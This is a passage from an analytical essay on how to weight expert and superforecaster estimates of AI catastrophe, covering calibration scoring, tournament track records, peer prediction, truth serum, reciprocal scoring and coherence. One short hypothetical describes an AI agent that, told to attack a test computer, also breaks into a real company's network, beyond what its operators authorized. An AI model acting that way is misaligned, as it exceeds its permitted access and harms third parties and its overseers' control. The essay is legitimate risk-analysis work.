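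The *information score* measures how narrow an expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible values. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst may give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a threshold. The analyst then averages the experts' answers using these weights, which is called a linear pool.

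Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, and any true answers outside their 90% ranges are split equally above and below. The information scores are made up.

| Expert | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| B | 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| C | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

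Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because half of the true answers fell outside those ranges. Calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely vary by more than a factor of a few, so an expert can't make up for being wrong too often by giving narrow ranges.

### Whether performance weights beat equal ones

Weighting experts by performance is worthwhile only if it gives better answers than weighting them equally. Cooke and colleagues checked this in 49 studies done after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. In each study, they set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and tested the pooled forecasts on the rest. With ten seed questions, for example, they used eight to set the weights and two to test them, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two.

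Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about one in five million. But success was measured by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets the weights. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

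Cooke and colleagues also looked at single best estimates. The simplest method is to average the experts' middle numbers, which gave 533 on the ground beef question, where the true value was 200. Across 570 questions, this method's typical error was 1.65 times that of performance weighting. It was 1.46 times that of pooling the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result. Moving from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%, and most of the improvement came from asking the experts how uncertain they were.

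Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could be luck. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its experts, so that "scrambled expert 1" had one person's answer to the first question and probably someone else's answer to the second. They did this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

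Some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know, and seed questions can identify them. About three quarters of the 530 experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their ranges. But seed questions identify the best experts reliably only if there are enough of them. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1, depending on which three questions were left out.

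Bolger and Rowe published an unfavorable evaluation of the method in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), points to the large public record of expert performance. Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues say that analysts with the right skills are hard to find, and they advise against posting a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping that enough of them reply. The surveys of AI researchers worked roughly that way, and they can't provide performance weights because they had no seed questions.

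A more basic difficulty in applying the classical model to AI catastrophe is that the two camps would probably disagree about which seed questions to use, just as they disagree about which field makes someone an expert on the subject. By contrast, nobody doubts that a question about Salmonella in ground beef tests knowledge of food safety.

### The tournament's record so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament accidentally produced something like a set of seed questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, while Cooke's studies used about 12 seed questions each on average. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in September 2025.

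Superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament were almost equally accurate when the experts forecast in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between a person at the 50th percentile and one at the 57th, which is small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On this record, someone combining forecasts has good reason to give the participants more weight than the public, but no reason to favor superforecasters over domain experts or the reverse.

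Individually, the participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An aggregator who weighted strictly by score would give the no-change rule at least as much weight as a typical participant. But that rule always gives human extinction a probability of zero, which few people would accept as evidence about AI. This suggests that success on these questions doesn't necessarily carry over to the long-run ones.

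The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither concerned researchers nor skeptics can use these results to claim that the other side forecasts less accurately.

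This doesn't prove that no relationship exists. Even if all 169 participants had been included, chance could easily hide a true correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. But if, as the figures suggest, accurate people are spread evenly among those with high and low estimates, giving them more weight will barely change the pooled estimate.

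### Choosing the yardstick

The two groups tie over all 38 questions, so there is no reason in their record to favor either one. Weighting the groups equally gives a 7.1% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. Weighting each person equally instead would again lower this to 4.6%.

A concerned researcher may object that a question about the price of hydrogen has little to do with AI. The domain experts did clearly better on four AI outcomes that the institute singled out. Three were scores on the language-model tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The fourth came in July 2025, when an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

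| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised every time. One common way to turn such a record into weights is to start with even odds between the groups and multiply by the ratio for each outcome. This is Bayes' rule, on the assumption that one group's probabilities are the right ones and the outcomes are independent. The four ratios multiply to about 65. Odds of 65 to 1 give the experts a weight of 0.985, and the estimate becomes

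2.13 + 9.87 × 0.985 ≈ 11.9%.

This is almost exactly the AI experts' own figure of 12%. By this measure, the superforecasters' opinion gets almost no weight, because of four questions out of 38.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. The three test scores all rose because language models improved faster than people expected, and the Olympiad result depended partly on the same progress. Anyone who guessed in 2022 that these models would improve quickly would probably have done well on all four questions. If the four outcomes provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds fall to the square root of 65, or about 8 to 1. If they provide only as much as one, the odds are about 2.8 to 1.

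| How much independent evidence the four outcomes contain | Odds for the experts | Experts' weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes | 65 to 1 | 0.985 | 11.9% |
| Two outcomes | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 10.9% |
| One outcome | 2.8 to 1 | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| None that bears on catastrophe | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 7.1% |

The four outcomes also weren't a random sample. The institute described them because they were surprising, and the 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress. Someone who chooses which questions to judge experts by after seeing the results can unintentionally choose the ones their own side got right.

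On the tournament's climate questions, both superforecasters and experts expected too much change, and the experts expected more of it. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These errors are weak evidence about the AI experts' judgment, because the experts on these questions were presumably climate specialists. A skeptic might still argue that specialists tend to overestimate how fast their own subject will change the world, and that AI specialists are doing so again.

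A skeptic could also count feared disasters that didn't happen, but each one adds very little evidence. If one forecaster gave a disaster a 1% chance, another gave it 5%, and it didn't happen, the ratio in favor of the first is only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04. It would take about a hundred independent questions like this to balance a ratio of 65 to 1. A concerned researcher may find this reassuring, since one real surprise should count for more than many uneventful years. A skeptic may object that it lets a few test scores outweigh a long history of false alarms.

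Either record is a defensible basis for weighting experts. Questions about AI are closer in subject to AI catastrophe than questions about hydrogen, while questions about feared disasters resemble it because it is also a feared disaster. Which similarity matters more depends on whether you think the danger comes mainly from AI's unusual speed or resembles dangers people feared earlier, and the two camps disagree about that too.

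### Predicting progress and predicting harm

Even if everyone agreed to use the AI questions, an expert's record on them would only show how well they predict what AI systems can do. A catastrophe also requires that powerful systems cause enormous harm and that people fail to prevent it, and a forecaster who is very good at predicting capabilities may be bad at predicting either of these. Similarly, an engineer who correctly predicted how fast aircraft would become in the 1950s wasn't necessarily a good judge of how many would crash.

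In both the 2023 project and the tournament, forecasters stayed far apart on the danger even when they expected, or assumed, similarly capable AI.

An aggregator could therefore try to use the record on progress only where it applies. One way is to split the estimate into the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and the chance of extinction if it does. We can roughly estimate the chance of arrival implied by each tournament group's forecasts by dividing its median for extinction by its median for extinction if such AI arrives. This gives about 23% for the superforecasters (0.225% divided by 1%) and about 33% for the experts (2% divided by 6%). These figures are only rough illustrations, because dividing two medians doesn't generally give the median chance of arrival, and the calculation ignores extinction by other routes.

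If the aggregator trusts the experts completely about progress, the chance of arrival is 33%. Weighting the two groups equally on the danger gives 3.5%, so the estimate for extinction is

33% × 3.5% ≈ 1.2%.

If the aggregator weights the groups equally on both progress and harm, the estimate is about 1.0%. Trusting the experts on progress, because of their better record there, raises it to 1.2%. Trusting them on harm as well would raise it to 2%, but the four AI outcomes don't provide a reason to do so.

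Questions about how AI systems behave would be more relevant. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, is told to attack a test computer and also breaks into a real company's network. A concerned researcher will probably say that the system pursued its goal beyond what its operators had authorized, as the theory predicts. A skeptic may say that badly configured software did something its operators didn't intend, that people noticed and stopped it, and that societies normally learn to handle a new technology this way.

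Both readings can fit the facts, so the incident should change the weights only if the camps had given it different probabilities beforehand. Suppose concerned researchers had put the chance of such a break-in within a year at 90% and skeptics had put it at 60%. The break-in would then favor the concerned researchers by a ratio of 1.5. But suppose the concerned researchers had also put a 10% chance on a break-in that nobody could contain for a month, and skeptics had put it at 1%. Because people did contain this one, the same incident would favor the skeptics on that question by 0.99 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.1.

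Someone has to write these questions down before the event, or each side will describe the incident in terms that favor its own forecast. Even agreed questions may not settle much, since participants in the 2023 project expected the answer to one of their strongest cruxes to narrow their disagreement very little.

### Huang's simulation

More access to track records can hurt, although we have assumed so far that it can only help and that a good record is at least some evidence of expertise. In a computer simulation in *Track Records*, by the University of Toronto philosopher Huang, everyone can see everyone else's complete and accurate record, and the community as a whole becomes less accurate by using these records.

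The simulated scientists try to work out whether a coin lands heads 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their credences, with random errors that are larger for some than for others. They also predict the next toss, and their record is the average accuracy of these predictions. Each scientist then consults those with the best records. Some consult only the top 5% of the community, and others as much as the top half.

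Each scientist's new credence is a weighted average of their own reading of the evidence and the average opinion of the people they consulted. If c is the weight on their own evidence, then for each possibility H,

new credence in H = c × (own credence after the toss) + (1 − c) × (average credence of those consulted).

Huang gave each scientist a random value of c between 0 and 1 and ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 steps each. She also ran a version in which scientists rated each other but ignored each other's opinions. These scientists were more accurate on average. Their ratings were also better, because those with the highest standing in the community were much more likely to have accurate beliefs.

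Early records are mostly luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have done well by chance, and the others start to copy them. Soon everybody believes roughly the same thing, and then even a long record can't separate the good scientists from the bad. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist says 70% while another says 72%. On her squared-error score, the better scientist gains an average of only 0.0004 per toss. By my calculation, that lead would take more than 8,000 tosses to reach twice its standard error.

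Huang tried two remedies. In the first, the scientists waited for 50 tosses before taking anyone's advice. This made the community much more accurate, because by then a good record usually meant good beliefs. In the second, half of the scientists chose their advisers at random. This preserved a wider range of opinions but helped only a little, since some of those advisers were bad. Huang doubts that either remedy is easy to apply. Scientists often can't wait for a long record, and each has an interest in consulting the sources that look best and leaving the random choices to others.

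The simulation leaves out a lot. Its scientists make random errors, whereas each camp in the AI dispute accuses the other of erring consistently in one direction. Other models give more hopeful results. In one by Bruner and Holman, which Huang discusses, people slowly learn whom to consult, and eventually the community's most reliable members study the evidence while the others listen to them.

The result is also about people who change their own beliefs after seeing the rankings. An outside aggregator who collects everyone's forecasts before calculating the weights doesn't cause any copying. But if forecasters see the published weights before the next round, those with low weights might move toward those with high ones, and the next pool would show more agreement without any new evidence.

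Huang's scientists have an easier task in one respect than anyone forecasting AI catastrophe, because every coin toss bears directly on the quantity they are trying to estimate. The tournament's 38 questions are about other things, and the four AI outcomes provide about as much evidence as one or two tosses, not 50. Weights of 65 to 1 after so little evidence look like the early stage of her simulation, when luck and skill are hard to tell apart.

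### What a longer record could add

The next tournament questions resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long run from those who forecast less well. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

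If he does, the ratio in favor of the experts will be 9. If he doesn't, the ratio in favor of the superforecasters will be 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09, which would barely change anyone's weights. A skeptic may also dislike having the answer depend on Bostrom, who helped develop the case for worrying about AI.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament scores, it also announced a longitudinal panel, which tracks the same experts' predictions of AI progress over time. The panel can build up a record much faster than a single tournament because the institute can keep asking new questions as old ones resolve. It can also show whether people who turn out to be wrong change their minds.

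The panel would be most useful for weighting experts if it asked about harm and control as well as progress, and if skeptics and concerned researchers both helped choose the questions before anyone made a forecast. They would still have to agree on how much each question should count. If they accepted the same 50 questions, 25 on what AI systems can do and 25 on the damage those systems cause, the experts might do better on the first 25 and the superforecasters on the rest. The two camps could then still draw opposite conclusions about whom to trust from the same record.

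## Scoring experts when no answer will arrive

When the truth isn't available, an aggregator can still score forecasts by comparing them with each other. Economists and psychologists have proposed many ways to do this. If these scores tracked accuracy, the aggregator could use them as weights now, without waiting for questions to resolve or judging experts by their training and affiliations.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods. He points out that paying for accuracy works especially badly for questions about catastrophe, because someone who expects to be paid only if the world survives does best by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

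### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) is about how to get honest reviews of things like products and academic papers. Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can reward lying. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers are satisfied 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If her pay depends on matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by saying she liked it.

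Under *peer prediction*, the buyer reports only whether she was satisfied. The organizer works out what her report implies about another buyer's review, and pays her according to how good that prediction turns out to be. If she says she was dissatisfied, the organizer predicts a 54% chance that the other buyer was satisfied. If she says she was satisfied, the organizer predicts 71%. With the logarithm of the predicted probability as the score, a dissatisfied buyer can expect

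0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69 if she tells the truth, and

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75 if she lies.

Telling the truth gives her the higher score, −0.69, so she should do it if she expects the other buyer to do the same. But if all the buyers agreed to say they were satisfied, each would score ln 0.71, or about −0.34, which is higher than they would score by being honest. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple version of this game many times. The players soon settled on false reports that paid more, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful.

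Applying the method to AI catastrophe is harder still, because the organizer has to know the equivalents of the 85% and the 45%, which are the share of informed people who would be worried if the danger were real and the share who would be worried if it weren't. A concerned researcher might say 85% and 20%. A skeptic who thinks the arguments are equally persuasive either way might say 60% for both. On the skeptic's figures, one person's worry doesn't help predict whether the next person will be worried, so the method can't reward honesty. An organizer who uses the researcher's figures has assumed that worry is evidence of danger.

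### Prelec's truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that doesn't require the organizer to know these figures. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for their own answer and for the percentage of people they expect to give each answer. A person who gives answer k receives the score

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × [x̄₁ ln(y₁ / x̄₁) + x̄₂ ln(y₂ / x̄₂) + …].

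Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The person's predictions are y₁, y₂ and so on, and α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero if the person's predictions match the actual shares exactly, and negative otherwise.

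Suppose an aggregator asks a large group whether AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, and 40% say yes, but everyone had predicted that 25% would. The first term of the score is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for those who said yes, and ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for those who said no. With α = 1, everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the people who said yes score 0.42 and the people who said no score −0.28.

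This is supposed to reward honesty because people should treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to think others will too, so they should expect their true opinion to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy later used the same two questions to choose an answer for the whole group. Their rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In the example, that is yes, although 60% said no. The rule can help when a mistake is widespread. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people will say yes and assume that nearly everyone agrees. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg will expect many others to get it wrong. More people will therefore answer no than the group predicted.

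In a simple model, the surprisingly popular answer is always right. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 43% chance that the danger is serious. They also agree that the evidence would convince 40% of people if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a person the evidence convinces should now put the probability at

(0.43 × 0.40) / (0.43 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.10) ≈ 75%,

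while a person it doesn't convince should put it at about 33%. The convinced person expects 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 32.5%, of the group to say yes. The unconvinced person expects about 20%. If 40% of the group are convinced, the average prediction is

0.4 × 32.5% + 0.6 × 20% = 25%.

The share of people saying yes will be 40% if the danger is serious and 10% if it isn't. Everyone predicts a share between the two, so an actual share above the average prediction means the danger is serious. If it weren't, 10% would say yes, while the average prediction would be about 21%.

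This depends on people starting from the same probability and agreeing on how convincing the evidence would be in each case. The group must also be large, and its members must answer honestly and see separate pieces of evidence. Lehmann notes that published datasets often show people starting from very different beliefs. Concerned researchers and skeptics also don't seem to agree on how convincing the arguments would be if there were no danger.

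The 25% might also be unrelated to the danger. Perhaps worried researchers keep quiet at work for fear of ridicule, so their colleagues underestimate how many of them there are. Worry would then be surprisingly popular whether or not AI was dangerous. If worried people got disproportionate press coverage, skepticism would be surprisingly popular instead. To decide which explanation is right, an aggregator needs a view about why people are worried.

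Experiments on the rule used questions whose answers the researchers knew. Prelec and colleagues found that it gave the right answer more often than majority voting or weighting votes by confidence. Lehmann is cautious about the result, because the participants did hardly better than chance and Prelec's team didn't compare the rule with the best existing ways of combining forecasts. Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original findings, but in their own study the rule didn't do significantly better than majority voting. In three further studies by Rutchick and colleagues, it did little better than simpler methods.

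In most tests of the truth serum, researchers have told participants only that honest answers would maximize their pay, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were actually giving away their earnings donated 44% of them. People answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%, but those who had been told that honesty paid said 47%. The method is useful when people are tempted to flatter themselves, but it would help less with AI catastrophe, where both camps mostly seem to mean what they say.

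Zhou and colleagues used the truth serum to score experts' long-range forecasts of energy prices. For one price, it penalized experts who predicted a moderate rise and rewarded those who predicted a smaller or larger one. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the experts didn't meet the method's assumptions.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

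Forecasters rewarded for matching one another could also settle on an answer that takes no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many will die in pandemics over the next century. All three would win the prize if they each lazily answered zero. But if they know that at least one of them will do the work regardless of what the others do, and they believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, the others should do the work too.

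To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online in June 2021 and asked them ten questions about June 30 of that year, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the true answers, another competed for prizes based on matching 17 superforecasters, and the third had its winners drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error relative to the average for the random-prize group.

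| Group | Best estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for the true answer | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People trying to match the superforecasters gave best estimates about as accurate as those of people trying to match the truth, though their full ranges scored slightly worse. They seem to have treated the two tasks as the same. Their median forecast for the number of earthquakes was 133, close to the 130 given by people paid for matching the truth and far from the superforecasters' own 180.

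The superforecasters in this experiment were competing for prizes based on the true answers, and they were more accurate than everyone else, so Karger and colleagues had chosen a good target. The experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody knows whether the target group is accurate.

Their other study had no answers to check. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19, and each forecaster was paid for matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Afterward, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they hadn't always reported their exact beliefs.

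The forecasters also predicted total deaths, and both of their median estimates were too low. They predicted about 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 for 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters who are scored on how closely they match each other will score well even when they make the same mistake.

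### Who the target is

Karger and colleagues have a mathematical model of what a forecaster should report. It assumes that she cares about the truth to a degree α and about the prize to a degree π. Her best report is then

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence, so each expert expects the others to agree with her on average and reports her own estimate. A concerned researcher who thinks skeptics are biased doesn't expect them to agree with her. If her estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12%, she expects the others to average 2.13%, and α equals π, she should report about 7.1%. With a larger prize, she should report a number even closer to 2.13%.

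Karger and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggest choosing a target group with a strong forecasting record, since there is then little reason to expect it to be biased. This works if both camps accept that a record on short-range questions carries over to AI catastrophe, but many concerned researchers don't.

The tournament avoided some of the difficulty by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say, so they didn't have to distort their own forecasts to score well. According to Hadshar, people in both groups with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The table shows the medians for AI by 2100.

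| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of experts by reciprocal score (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

If an aggregator gave the two groups equal weight but counted only the top fifth of each, the estimate for catastrophe would fall from 7.1% to 2.4%, and the estimate for extinction from 1.7% to 0.16%.

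Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, which could support the argument that the best judges of other people's forecasts are probably the best forecasters. She adds that nobody has established the same correlation for long-range forecasts. The superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's habits. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. This counts a little against the charge that the superforecasters were uninformed, since they knew what the experts believed.

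People with low estimates may also have an advantage unrelated to skill. Suppose people guess a group's median by going halfway between the true median and their own estimate, and their penalty is the squared error in percentage points. One person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both guess the medians of two groups, which are actually 2.13% and 12%. The first person's total penalty is then nearly five times the second's. But if people think in ratios, so that halfway between 1% and 100% is 10%, the second person's penalty is more than twice the first's. Reciprocal scores may therefore depend partly on how people's own views distort their guesses, not only on how well they understand the other camp.

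Reciprocal scoring can make forecasters work harder, but someone still has to decide which group they should try to match. That choice matters because people paid to predict the superforecasters' median should give much lower estimates than people paid to predict the AI experts' median.

The same paper describes a variant that may suit a dispute like this better. Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thought about China and suggested that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. Applied to AI, this would reward a skeptic who could predict the concerned camp's forecasts and a concerned researcher who could predict the skeptics'. Both camps could accept it as a test of understanding, but two people who understand both camps perfectly can still disagree about which is right, as most participants in the 2023 project did.

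### Later versions

Lehmann thinks these methods are mostly too complicated, because people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. Some newer ones are simpler, such as peer betting, which Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested in a 2025 paper. In peer betting, people in effect bet on whether others will give the same answer as they do. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen. They could draw marbles from the chosen box, but only by doing extra unpaid work. People paid for the right answer did the most work, people betting on each other's answers did less, and people on a flat fee did the least. Those who did more work also guessed better.

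This result would be important if the two camps disagreed because forecasters were lazy, but the median skeptic in the 2023 project spent 80 hours on the question and hardly changed their forecast.

Another 2025 study, by Atanasov and colleagues, is closer to the problem of AI catastrophe because it concerned low-probability events. Scoring forecasters against the crowd's combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the true outcome. This is encouraging, but the crowd's forecast is a good substitute for the truth only if the crowd is roughly right.

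*Full accuracy scoring*, which Atanasov and colleagues proposed in 2023, scores forecasts on resolved questions by their outcomes and forecasts on unresolved ones by comparison with the crowd. In two datasets from past tournaments, it identified skilled forecasters better than their track records alone did, especially when those records were short. Most questions from the 2022 tournament are still open, so scores there would depend mainly on comparison with the crowd, which was a very good guide to skill in one dataset and a poor one in the other. On AI catastrophe, the crowd would be mostly superforecasters, so its median would probably be close to theirs, and most of the AI experts would look inaccurate.

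Markets can work the same way. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which people trade one after another, trading may close at random after any trade, and traders are paid according to the final price. Lehmann describes two earlier experiments with similar markets. In one, they were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but few participants passed a test of their understanding of the rules. In the other, with 78 participants, three versions did slightly worse than an ordinary market. In all such markets, a trader who is sure the price is wrong makes money only if later traders agree.

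### Coherence

An aggregator doesn't need to choose a target group to check whether a forecaster's credences obey the rules of probability. For example, if every extinction counts as a catastrophe, someone who thinks extinction is more likely than catastrophe has made a mistake, and both camps can see that.

A forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe would score better with different numbers however events turned out. For example, if a forecaster gives extinction 5% and catastrophe 3%, changing both figures to 4% reduces the total squared error in every case, as the table shows.

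| What happens | 5% and 3% | 4% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0.9434 | 0.9232 |
| Extinction | 1.8434 | 1.8432 |

The second column is lower in every row, so the forecaster should accept the change even without knowing how dangerous AI is. But the improvement is tiny in the first and last rows, and the change barely affects the pooled estimate.

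Coherence is probably some guide to accuracy on ordinary questions, because careless people are likely to be both incoherent and inaccurate. But it can't show whose estimate of AI catastrophe is better, since LeCun and Yampolskiy can both be perfectly coherent even though at least one of them must be far from right. Requiring coherence would also exclude few people. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues dropped 72 of 1,479 online participants, about 5%, for giving logically impossible answers to at least two of the ten questions. Experienced forecasters would presumably make fewer such errors.

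The tournament's medians pass the simplest tests of consistency, since both groups rated extinction less likely than catastrophe and gave higher risks for later dates. But an aggregator needs to test each person's forecasts, because group medians can hide contradictions or seem to create them. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, while their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and causes outside human control add up to only about 0.47%. This gap may not be a mistake, because medians don't have to add up even when each person's figures do, and some forecasters may have had other causes in mind.

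Some checks are more demanding. Suppose a superforecaster gives extinction from AI by 2100 a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. Their overall probability must then be at least 0.5%. If they had said 0.225%, the median among those who answered the follow-up survey, they would have to raise that figure, lower the 1%, or lower the 50%.

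The same thing happens with longer arguments. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power by giving probabilities to a series of steps, each assuming the ones before it. He gave 65% to such capable systems being feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. He then gave 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that cause enormous damage. Together, these make

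0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 13.5%.

A skeptic who accepts all four figures but puts the chance of such damage at 1% is incoherent. A concerned researcher will say the skeptic should raise the 1% to 13.5%. But the skeptic can reply that 13.5% is absurd, so at least one step must be much less likely than it seemed, and lower the 40% to 3%. Either change makes the estimates coherent, and the rules of probability don't favor one over the other.

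## Whether a view-neutral criterion can exist

When credentials, signs of bias, track records or coherence checks are used to weight people who forecast AI catastrophe, either the two camps do about equally well or one camp has a reason to reject the test. This may be a coincidence, and someone could still find a better test. But there is also a general argument that no test can do what an aggregator wants.

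A *view-neutral criterion* is a test of reliability that an aggregator can justify and apply without assuming an answer to the disputed question or to contested allied questions. The argument that there is no such thing goes like this:

1. A criterion is useful only if people who do well on it are more likely to be right about AI catastrophe.
2. Nobody can observe that connection, because the catastrophe question is unresolvable. The aggregator has to infer it from how people do on other questions.
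3. The inference is good only if the other questions resemble the catastrophe question in the ways that matter.
4. The camps disagree about which ways matter, largely because they disagree about AI.
5. So any aggregator who relies on a criterion has taken a side.

### How much the argument proves

Some inferences from other questions to AI are safe. Everyone would discount Elga's drunk forecaster on AI as much as on the weather, so the fourth premise is false for sobriety and a few other very general tests.

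It is more plausible when a test measures something specific. Suppose people who pass a test of short-range forecasting are right 70% of the time on hard yes-or-no questions, while people who fail it are right half the time. Let t be the share of this advantage that carries over to the question of whether the risk from AI is high. Someone who passes is then right about the risk with probability 50% + 20% × t. If an aggregator with no other evidence hears from one such person that the risk is low, the probability that it is low depends on t:

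| Share of the advantage that carries over (t) | Probability that the risk is low |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 40% |

The last row would be correct if short-range forecasting contests made people worse at foreseeing a break with the past. Many skeptics would choose a row near the top, and many concerned researchers would choose one near the bottom. The two groups could agree about who passed the test and still disagree about how much passing should count.

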